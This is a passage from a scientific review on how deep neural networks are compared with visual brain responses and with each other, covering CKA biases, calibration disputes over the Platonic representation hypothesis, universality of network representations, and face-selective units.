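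The criterion also has weaknesses. Höfling and colleagues chose each layer for its score, so another layer of the same model might have had a better pattern. They compared the brain patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections, averaged over 1,065 people, and found a good match in V1 (0.82) and V2 (0.80), but the match was above chance in only six regions. A model could also reproduce all these relations between regions by a different procedure, so a good pattern would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a good score, but not proof.

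### Which part of the response a model predicts

Two models can also get the same score in one brain region while predicting different aspects of its response. One might predict a single dimension very well, and the other several dimensions moderately well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using the fMRI responses of eight people to 515 photographs, in areas from V1 to V4.

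Because each person saw each photograph several times, Nakamura and colleagues could split the repeats in half and predict one half from the other. The dimensions that came through reliably are the reproducible part of that person's response, and the first three carried 88.6% of the weight. They then predicted the same responses from a network or from another person, and measured how much of each reproducible dimension $u_j$ the predictions covered:

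$$\text{coverage}_j = \lVert Q^{\top} u_j \rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the predicted responses. Coverage is 1 if the dimension lies entirely within the space of predictions and 0 if the predictions miss it. Predictions from another person's brain covered 96% of the leading dimension and, on a weighted average, 87% of the first ten.

One comparison used 29 pairs, each made up of a trained network and a network of the same design with random weights. The two networks in a pair predicted brain responses almost equally accurately, with a mean difference of 0.0024, but the trained networks covered more of the reproducible dimensions, by 0.149 on average. In 23 of the 29 pairs, the difference in coverage was larger than in 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains, and the trained network had the greater coverage in 21 of those 23.

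Accuracy therefore missed a real difference, which makes it a worse measure of likeness. But the difference supports the view that training makes networks more brain-like, so a benchmark that showed a tie would have hidden evidence for an optimisation explanation. Nakamura and colleagues warn that high coverage does not make a whole network brain-like. Coverage measures whether a dimension lies within the network's predictions, not how accurately the network predicts it, and they have tested only early and intermediate visual areas.

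### Control without a mechanism

Some researchers have used networks to control brain activity as well as predict it. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from V4 in macaques, then used it to design new images. Some of these images drove a chosen site beyond its usual maximum for natural images. The team designed others to activate one recorded site while silencing the rest. Grujičić and Illari point out in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses* that Bowers and colleagues overlooked this kind of evidence. It supports the use of networks as predictors more strongly than any benchmark does, because the predictions held for images unlike those used for fitting.

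Grujičić and Illari nevertheless deny that it amounts to a mechanistic explanation. They follow the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, for whom discovering a mechanism means dividing a system into parts and its work into operations, and finding which part performs which operation. Driving a site in V4 helps to identify a part, but does not show what that part contributes to recognising an object. The fitted weights are a further problem, because a weighted sum of units can predict a neuron's activity from information that the network never uses to recognise objects.

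In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love replaced the activity of a network layer with brain data and tested whether the network could still recognise objects. If the later layers can use a brain area's activity, that area and the replaced layer may perform similar operations. But Grujičić and Illari find that the available evidence about which brain areas perform which operations is contradictory, so it does not rule out enough possible mechanisms.

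## Is the convergence among models real or produced by the measure?

The best-known evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis is that language models that predict text better also align more closely with vision networks. In 2026 four groups re-examined this trend, mostly with the models and the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues had used. They disagree about how much of the trend comes from the measures and what the models have in common once that part is removed.

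### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Two unrelated representations should score zero. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can give them a high score, and that this chance score rises with the number of units in a layer.

Suppose two layers have $d$ units each, and their activity on $n$ inputs consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA adds up the $d^2$ squared entries of $X_c^\top Y_c$. Each entry is a sum of $n$ random products, so it averages zero, but its square averages about $n$. The numerator is therefore about $nd^2$. In the denominator, $X_c^\top X_c$ has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$, plus nearly $d^2$ other entries whose squares average about $n$. Its squared norm is about $dn^2 + d^2n$, and the same goes for $Y$. So

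$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{dn^2 + d^2n} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers score 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. So a larger language model could appear more aligned with a vision network just because it is wider.

Real activity is less random than this because units duplicate one another. A layer with thousands of units may vary mainly along a few dozen directions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the average score over all random pairings of the inputs is exactly $\sqrt{p_X p_Y}/(n-1)$, where $p$ is the effective number of directions along which a representation varies. Two layers with 50 effective directions each would score about 0.05 by chance, however many units they had. The bias still matters in practice. Among related vision networks of different sizes, Gröger and colleagues found that the chance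 level rose with the networks' combined width (correlation 0.88).

Depth adds a second bias, because Huh and colleagues kept the best score from all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The best of 100 independent random scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still have more chances at a high score.

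Width hardly affects mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. If two models' lists of $k$ neighbours are random draws from the other $n-1$ items, they share $k^2/(n-1)$ items on average, or a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of each list. For $k=10$ and 1,024 items, that fraction is about 0.01 at any width. RSA, which many of the brain studies use, also stays near zero for unrelated representations.

### What survives shuffling

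To correct both biases, Gröger and colleagues reassign the captions to the images at random and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this several hundred times and take as a threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. This rescaling was applied to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision network and a language model, and the correlation between the rescaled scores and the language models' capability was then computed.

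| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A rise in raw CKA is therefore poor evidence that models are converging. But all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models share some overall arrangement. The tendency for this similarity to grow with capability mostly disappeared, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

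Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends only on the exact distances between very close items. After calibration, its scores were indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations, and present it as a narrower version of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but not necessarily vice versa.

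Shuffling corrects for chance similarity but not for similarity that comes from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models with random weights are more similar to each other than trained ones are. Shuffling cannot detect this architectural similarity because it exists only when both models receive the same inputs in the same order. Studies of models with a common architecture therefore also need untrained models as a baseline. The problem is less serious when comparing an image model with a text model, because their inputs are quite different.

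### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues object to how the correction treats the best pair of layers. When the highest raw score and the highest chance level come from different layers, calibration subtracts a chance level that has little to do with the score. This can reverse a trend, as an invented example shows.

| Language model | Best raw CKA | Chance level at those layers | Highest chance level at any layers | Calibrated score |
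|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Larger | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

At its best layers the larger model is further above chance than the smaller one, yet it ends up with the lower score.

Something like this seems to have happened in real models. In four families of language models, the calibration threshold tracked the highest chance level at any pair of layers. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA. In Pythia, where raw similarity grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

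This is not enough to establish global convergence. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA trend would survive calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed, to −0.88. The two groups' results for chance-corrected CKA also differ. After calibration, its trend vanished in Gröger and colleagues' pooled data but barely changed within any of the four families. It is still unclear whether overall geometry converges as models grow.

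Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before comparing models. Without the cap, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed direction, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This less noticed result covers one model family at one depth, but it should worry everyone in the debate because even the local trend, which survives calibration so well, can depend on a routine step in preparing the data.

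### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Koepke and colleagues question whether the surviving agreement is local. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which may not be very close. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection in which each model looks for neighbours. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in the vision network DINOv2 and those in the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, but at 0.008 the two models share less than one neighbour in a hundred.

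The larger collection tests whether the models agree on finer distinctions. In a small one, a photograph of a sports car and its caption may both be matched to the same other vehicle because nothing closer is available. Among millions of items, the vision network can match the photograph to a car seen from the same angle, while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make. Both matches are closer than before, but they no longer correspond to the same item.

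When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Similarly, in a collection of a million, the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. The original trend therefore concerns broad similarity, roughly at the level of categories. This also narrows the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the neighbourhoods that survived calibration also contained 1% of the collection.

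Overlap might have collapsed for any two models in a collection that large, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on models that take the same kind of input. As the collection grew to a million, agreement on the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Models from the same family are more likely to agree, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, also held up much better than agreement between any image model and text model. The measure can therefore detect fine-grained agreement in a large collection when it exists.

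Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 256 and 16,384 images. Each doubling cut the overlap by about a third for image–text pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision networks, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random weights. If the overlap were due to chance alone, each doubling would halve it. They describe the collapse as at least partly a change of scale. Koepke and colleagues' explanation also invokes scale, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis. Both sets of results indicate that images and text share less fine structure than two vision networks do.

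### Captions and many-to-many pairs

Defenders of the hypothesis can attribute the low overlap between vision and language models to the captions, because a Wikipedia caption leaves out most of what its picture shows. Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. The longer descriptions increased the overlap, but it still fell steeply as the collection grew. On ImageNet photographs, the overlap levelled off once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision networks.

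Koepke and colleagues also used those photographs to examine what the two kinds of model share. They reduced a vision network and a language model to their strongest directions of variation and compared them by RSA. The score peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For pairs of models of the same kind, it fell by at most 0.02. Each model used the weaker directions consistently, so they were not noise, but the other model arranged the same items differently along them.

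One of their results fits less well with the idea that the models share coarse structure but not fine structure. Image–text agreement was 77–85% of the agreement among vision networks within single categories, but only 51–58% across all pairs of images. If the models shared little beyond categories, the percentage should have been lower within categories. However, vision networks may agree less with each other within a category, which would raise the percentage there.

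One caption can also fit many photographs, and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of this with a dataset of 12 generated images per caption. As they added the images, neighbour overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but RSA and CKA hardly changed. Overlap fell because an image's nearest neighbours were now the other images for its caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours had to be other captions. As Koepke and colleagues accept, the drop is a fault of the measure, so it isn't evidence that the representations differ. But it does mean that the one-to-one pairs in the original study favoured a high score.

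They also tested whether the original trend had continued by fitting a line to the language models that Huh and colleagues used and extending it to 36 newer ones. The line still predicted alignment somewhat when they measured capability by text prediction or common sense. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it was less accurate than guessing the newer models' average alignment. Models that did better on these tests were not more aligned with DINOv2, the vision network. However, they used the same vision network for every comparison, which may limit how far alignment can rise.

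### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways. It is local rather than global, and it records only which items are related, not how far apart they are. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, which covers the whole collection but ignores distances.

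To build the tree, one goes through all pairs of items from the closest to the most distant and links each pair, unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. The process ends when every item hangs together, with $n-1$ links. A collection with a cluster of animals and a cluster of tools would have short links inside each cluster and a single long one between them. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the two models' sets of links, the score is

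$$S_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on this measure. The score generally rose with capability, and across the pairs its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The team then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

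where $\tilde d$ is a distance after rescaling and $\tau$ now sets how much disagreement is tolerable. At $\tau = 1$, a 10% difference in length leaves a weight of 0.91. At $\tau = 0.01$, even a 1% difference cuts the weight to 0.37.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, and the last row requires near-identical distances. A more informative result is that scores also rose less steeply with capability as the tolerance shrank, at both scales. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

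The global half of that conclusion is weak. The tree always links an item to its nearest neighbour, because the item has no links yet when that pair is considered. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that image and text models shared. Tree overlap is therefore largely nearest-neighbour overlap, which would explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which join separate groups of items, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

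The other half, agreement on order without agreement on distance, is possible in principle. Shi and colleagues proved it for two idealised learners with different contrastive objectives and unlimited data. Where one learner places two items at a squared distance $D$, the other places them at

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/2t}\right),$$

where $t$ is a setting of the objective. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every pair keeps its place in the order while long distances shrink relative to short ones. This also narrows the original proof sketch, in which image and text learners agreed on all distances. They do so only if both have the same objective.

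Real vision and language models don't fit this pattern. If they differed only in how they stretch distances, a rising curve would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted first a straight line to the distances and then any rising curve, but the curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement. The models order many pairs differently, so "same structure, different distances" describes the links they share but not the whole representations.

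### A test for the remaining claims

Phillip Isola's published comments on the dispute predate these papers. He told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that half the community thought the hypothesis was obvious and the other half thought it was obviously wrong, and that he and his co-authors were happy with that. Koepke and colleagues thank him for discussing their disagreement openly but don't report his answers.

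None of the four groups refutes convergence in the limit, and all of them find more agreement between images and text than chance would produce. They do undermine the step from the 2024 trend to a single detailed representation. To find out whether fine agreement is on its way, researchers would have to improve the vision and language models together and compare image–text pairs with same-kind pairs at several levels of detail. Let $f = k/n$ be the share of the collection that counts as a neighbourhood and $K$ the models' capability. The quantity to follow is

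$$R(f, K) = \frac{A_{\text{image–text}}(f,K)}{A_{\text{same kind}}(f,K)},$$

where $A$ is neighbour overlap minus its chance level. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that $R$ rises towards 1 at every $f$, including very small ones. If images and text share only coarse structure, $R$ should level off well below 1 at small $f$ however capable the models become.

The same-kind pairs should come from different families, or the standard will be too high. The captions should be detailed, and the score should not penalise items with several correct partners. Researchers would also have to choose the layers and the treatment of extreme activations in advance, since either choice can reverse a trend. Neighbour overlap does not measure distances, so they would also need to use chance-corrected CKA at the same layers to test whether the overall geometry converges.

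## Which ingredient of a network makes it predict the brain?

Comparing networks can show which constraint shaped the brain only if some networks are more brain-like than others. If every competent network learns the same brain-like representation, a network trained to name objects and one trained to match pictures with captions will fit the brain equally well, and neither fit will be evidence about which task shaped the brain. A property of the brain that every competent network shares can't be explained by one particular task.

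Supporters and critics of universality debated this conflict in August 2025 at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN). Michael Bonner, Eghbal Hosseini and Brian Cheung, a co-author of the Platonic representation hypothesis, defended universality. Jenelle Feather, Alex Williams and Tal Golan, who had worked on metamers, unit matching and controversial stimuli, argued against it. The session's abstract, CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), splits the hypothesis into the claims that components shared across networks also occur in humans and that components peculiar to one network do not. According to the abstract, "model comparison is futile" if the hypothesis holds.

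The second claim matters more, because comparing networks would still be worthwhile if the brain had all the universal components and also some that develop only in networks trained on a certain task. The best evidence for the second claim is Chen and Bonner's finding that hardly any network-specific dimensions matched the visual cortex, although their networks varied in only a few ways. Even if both claims hold, "futile" is too strong. Some networks, such as untrained ones, would still match poorly, so researchers could learn what a network needs to develop the common representation, but they couldn't use a good match to choose between two objectives that both produce it.

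### Nine networks before and after fitting

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI responses from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of 24 people. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters, but all had been trained to name the objects in ImageNet. The study tested people and networks on the same 62 pictures of faces, objects and places on a grey background.

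Storrs and colleagues ran RSA in two versions. In one, they left the features in each layer as training had produced them. In the other, they reduced each layer to its 100 strongest dimensions, computed a table of distances $D^{(k)}$ for each dimension, and looked for the weights that best reproduced the distances in IT:

$$\hat D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\, D^{(k)}_{ij}, \qquad w_k \ge 0.$$

Both versions also weighted the layers relative to each other, and the test always used people and pictures left out of the fit.

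With the features left alone, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differ from one another. After reweighting, none did. The average share of explainable variation that the networks captured was:

| | Features left alone | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | about 20% | 48% |

An invented example shows how reweighting can make two networks predict IT equally well. Suppose the distances in IT are 0.8 times the distances in shape plus 0.2 times the distances in colour, and that the two kinds of distance are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and network B uses 0.1 and 0.9. Without fitting, A correlates with IT at 0.99 and B at 0.35. When the weights are fitted to IT, both reach 1, because both networks contain shape and colour and differ only in how they weight them.

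Whether that difference matters depends on the question. If the images an animal grows up with determine how much of its cortex deals with shape, then an optimisation explanation must also account for the proportions, and reweighting removes the evidence about them. Storrs and colleagues suggest comparing unfitted networks when the question is about visual experience.

But fitting also made some differences clearer. Reweighting widened the gap between trained and untrained networks from about 8 percentage points to 27, and it brought out the expected order of layers. The best match to V1 came 48% of the way through a network and the best match to IT came 70% of the way through. Without fitting, the networks had shown no such order.

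All nine networks were convolutional and were trained on the same task with nearly the same images. Their equal success at predicting the brain after fitting is therefore evidence about architecture within one family, not about objectives or images. The fMRI data are also noisy, which makes people look more different from one another than they are and makes it easier for two networks to count as equivalent.

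Networks can also share failures. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. None fully captured the higher-level representation of real objects, and the results were similar regardless of architecture, training, or whether the network had recurrent processing (feedback loops). Ingredients that varied among the networks can't explain a shortfall they all share, so ranking these networks would not show what is missing.

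### What a linear fit can conceal

Linear predictivity is more flexible than the reweighting that Storrs and colleagues used. Their method could stretch a network's dimensions but not mix them, whereas regression finds a separate mixture for every voxel. Höfling and colleagues fitted each voxel using 5,919 network features and 1,000 videos. A penalty on large weights and a test on new videos prevent overfitting from being mistaken for success, but quite different networks can still contain mixtures that predict equally well.

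A network may not need to be trained on a task to predict the brain well. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks that learned only to reproduce fMRI responses in regions selective for faces, bodies, words and scenes. These networks rivalled the best task-trained networks at predicting the responses. So when a task-trained network predicts one of these regions well, that is only weak evidence that the region evolved or learned to do the same task.

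Stricter comparisons reveal some differences between networks. Storrs and colleagues found differences when they compared networks without fitting the networks' features to the brain data, and Höfling and colleagues found them by comparing patterns of relations between brain regions. Changing the stimuli can also reveal differences. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* cites a 2026 study in which networks that predicted responses to natural scenes well failed on synthetic images.

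### Architecture, objective or images

Surveys of existing networks mostly find that architecture matters little. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, compared 72 networks and found that removing convolution from the architecture made very little difference to how well a network fit human fMRI data. The training task had clear effects, with relatively good predictions from networks trained to name categories or trained without labels.

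According to Höfling and colleagues, a larger 2024 study by Conwell's team found that vastly different architectures achieved similar alignment, and that the variety of a network's training images, its "visual diet", was the most consistent influence. Höfling and colleagues' own results fit this. Their 26 weakest networks had learned different tasks from the same 4 million indoor scenes. All 26 were based on ResNet-50, but a version of CLIP with that architecture was among the best, so the architecture is unlikely to explain their weak results. Narrow tasks might still explain them, since Mahner and colleagues found that the task mattered for universality among copies of ResNet-50.

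Existing networks usually differ in several ways at once, so Raugel and colleagues trained their own to separate the effects. Training raised the average correlation between predicted and real fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09 in a network with 7 billion parameters, and the correlation reached half its final value about 2% of the way through. Size mattered much less, since going from 21 million parameters to 1.1 billion in a separate set of runs raised the correlation by only 11%. Networks trained on human-centred pictures also predicted the responses better than those trained on satellite or cell images.

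Raugel and colleagues also found that networks came to match early visual areas soon after training began and the prefrontal cortex much later. Regions that expand more between infancy and adulthood tended to be matched later (a correlation of 0.88). This order resembles the way the brain matures, but it could also arise because any system learns simple features faster than complex ones.

*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (November 2026) compares training methods while holding architecture and images constant. Ordinary training on labels predicted V1 only modestly better than random weights did, and hand-designed filters beat all the learned networks. Adversarial training predicted both V1 and V2 significantly better than ordinary training did. It had also made metamers easier for people to recognise in the experiments by Feather and colleagues,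 so it has now done better on two quite different tests. On this evidence, learning to name objects explains little about V1, and resistance to small disturbances of the image may explain more.

A richer training objective can also improve predictions of higher visual areas. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn captions of natural scenes into embeddings. These predicted the fMRI responses of eight people who had seen only the pictures. Embeddings of whole captions matched higher visual areas better than embeddings of the object categories, of the nouns or verbs alone, or of each word separately. Word order hardly mattered, because scrambling a caption barely changed its embedding (a correlation of 0.91).

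Doerig and colleagues then trained vision networks to produce the caption embedding from the picture. These networks matched the brain better than many leading networks trained on far more data. The two groups differed in more than their training objective, so this ranking alone doesn't show that the objective made the difference. The comparison of captions is better controlled, and it suggests that higher visual areas represent more than a list of objects. It doesn't show that the brain learns from language, because a caption also records what people notice in a scene, and the visual system could represent that for reasons unrelated to language.

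### Better recognition without better prediction

Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that networks better at recognising objects also predicted IT better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this relationship has reversed. On Brain-Score, the best predictions of IT improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the neural variation. Among more accurate networks, the best predictions got worse.

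The reversal also appeared in a second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which named objects about as accurately as people and four of which did better. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with better-than-human accuracy, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, prediction improved with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, depth, architecture nor variety of training data explained the differences. (The more accurate networks may also vary less in these respects, which would make any effect harder to find.)

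This is awkward for both main views. If networks were converging on a brain-like representation, prediction should level off near its maximum rather than fall. If object recognition had shaped IT, optimising a network further for it should not make the network less like IT. A defender of the optimisation view can reply that naming ImageNet pictures more accurately than people do is no longer the task that people's brains face.

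Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use different cues. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training matched best, capturing about half of the variation in people's markings. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people had marked improved their prediction of IT. This is better evidence about the missing ingredient than the decline, because the researchers changed the cues deliberately.

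Other studies find that similarity to the brain levels off instead of falling. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports on more than 600 networks trained from scratch under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, this similarity levelled off while similarity to behaviour kept rising. Linsley and colleagues used ready-made networks with many different training recipes, so a change in recipes might account for part of the decline they found.

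The result also depends on the brain region and the measure. Raugel and colleagues found that size helped mainly in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, it helped only among the smallest networks. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured whether a network's layers match the brain's areas in the right order. Many kinds of network lost this order as they got larger, but in CLIP the match improved.

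Larger networks can score higher simply because they usually have wider layers, which give a linear fit more features to use. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews conflicting results on the effect of size in language models. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Raugel and colleagues also used a linear fit, so width could account for part of the small gain they found from size.

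### Explaining what networks share and what they don't

One way to resolve the conflict is to explain the common part of the representation by what all the objectives have in common. Storrs and colleagues lean this way, concluding that the networks' common design, a deep hierarchy of nonlinear filters that each process a small part of the image, matters more than their differences. Testing such an explanation still requires a comparison with networks that lack the common ingredient. Untrained networks match the brain less well, so the common design isn't enough by itself. Networks trained on satellite or cell images did become more brain-like, so part of the match requires only natural images of some kind. The explanation is therefore very general and would apply to almost any animal with eyes.

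Höfling and colleagues suggest how this could account for the history of the field. Natural scenes have strong regularities, and both brains and networks may adapt to them whatever their task. Early gains in accuracy would have brought networks closer to this common basis, and therefore to the brain. Further gains could then come from solutions that brains don't use. This explains the rise and the plateau in how well networks predict the brain, but it explains the fall only if the new solutions displace the common basis or make it a smaller part of the network's activity.

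A property shared by networks with different objectives can also explain why they match the brain. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* measures how much a network separates features of a scene, such as an object's pose, the background and the lighting, into different directions of its activity. Networks with greater separation generally predicted neural responses better, while those whose activity hardly changed with an object's pose predicted them worse. If the inferior temporal cortex (IT) has to preserve this information, any objective that also requires preserving it could produce the match.

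The other solution is to use contrasts only for properties on which networks differ, as the face studies did. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* gives an example from the ventral temporal cortex, which includes human IT. The front part of this cortex tends to respond to objects shaped like animals as it does to animals. A network fine-tuned to have this bias correlated with the front part at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network fine-tuned towards the opposite bias and 0.08 for a standard one. Further back, it had no significant advantage over the network with the opposite bias. The gain occurred where the researchers had predicted it, which a general improvement in the network would not explain. But all the correlations are low. The researchers also trained the bias in directly, so the result doesn't show why people have it.

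These two resolutions are compatible because they apply to different properties. The second claim in the CCN abstract, that nothing peculiar to some networks is also in the brain, remains in dispute. Hosseini and colleagues found that, on average, networks predict the brain worse on stimuli where they disagree. This seems to support the claim, but an average over networks can't settle it. When networks disagree, most of them must differ from the brain even if one kind is exactly right, so average prediction should get worse whether or not the claim is true. It would be more informative to check whether the same kind of network consistently predicts the brain better than the others.

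An experiment could test this by crossing several tasks with several image collections and architectures, with repeated training runs for each combination. Researchers would first predict a brain region from the dimensions that all the networks share, and then add dimensions found only in networks with ingredient $c$, such as the task of identifying faces. The gain on new people and new images is

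$$\Delta_c = R^2(\text{shared} + c) - R^2(\text{shared}),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of explainable variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared dimensions explain 40% of the variation in a face area. Adding ten dimensions peculiar to face-identifying networks raises this to 46%, and adding ten peculiar to car-identifying networks raises it to 40.5%. The task of identifying faces would then explain something about the area that universality can't.

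The universal hypothesis predicts a gain in prediction near zero for every ingredient. An optimisation explanation predicts a clear gain for the right task in the right region, whatever the architecture and images. The test should use images on which the networks disagree, because on ordinary photographs the shared dimensions could substitute for the specific ones. Researchers would also need to limit how freely the fit can mix dimensions, and to check that another person's brain shows the same extra component. Otherwise, a gain of zero might only mean that the fit was too flexible, or the fMRI data too noisy, to reveal a real gain.

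## Do optimisation explanations survive stricter tests? Face areas and grid cells

An optimisation explanation of a brain property assumes that the network and the brain share that property, and that the task, rather than some other choice the researchers made, produced it in the network. A 2026 study challenges the first assumption for the brain's face area. Researchers have been arguing since 2022 about the second assumption for grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

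### What counts as face-selective

A unit or voxel counts as face-selective if it responds more to faces than to other things. This covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to almost everything but slightly more to faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, therefore tested whether selective units in networks respond to individual pictures the same way selective brain regions do.

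They tested 20 untrained networks and 35 trained ones that differed in architecture, training images and task. To find selective units, they used a localiser, a set of pictures that neuroscientists show people in a scanner to find category-selective brain regions. It has 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond more to faces than to each of the other five groups, by a strict statistical threshold. The trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, and these units kept their preferences on new pictures. No untrained network had units that met the threshold for all three categories.

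The brain data came from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs three times. For each photograph, Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged the response over a brain region and over the corresponding selective units in a network. They then correlated these averages across photographs, both between people and between people and networks. Noise in the recordings lowers such correlations, so they corrected each one:

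$$\tilde r = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}},$$

where $r_{12}$ is the raw correlation between the two systems, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ measure how consistently each responds when it sees the same pictures again. A network always responds identically, so its consistency is 1. If two people's regions each have a consistency of 0.6 and correlate with each other at 0.6, the corrected value is 1. A network that correlates at 0.6 with one of these regions gets only 0.77.

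The table compares agreement between people with the shortfall of SigLIP2, the network that best matched the brain on a separate set of photographs.

| Brain region | Average response: between people | Average response: network's shortfall | RSA: between people | RSA: network's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face area | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Body area | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Scene area | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

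Values can exceed 1 because the consistencies are estimates. Category regions are very similar across people, and the network matches them much less closely than one person's regions match another's, especially in how it arranges pictures relative to one another. A brain region with a different preference often resembled the target region more than the network's units did. For example, the body area was closer to the face area than face-selective units were.

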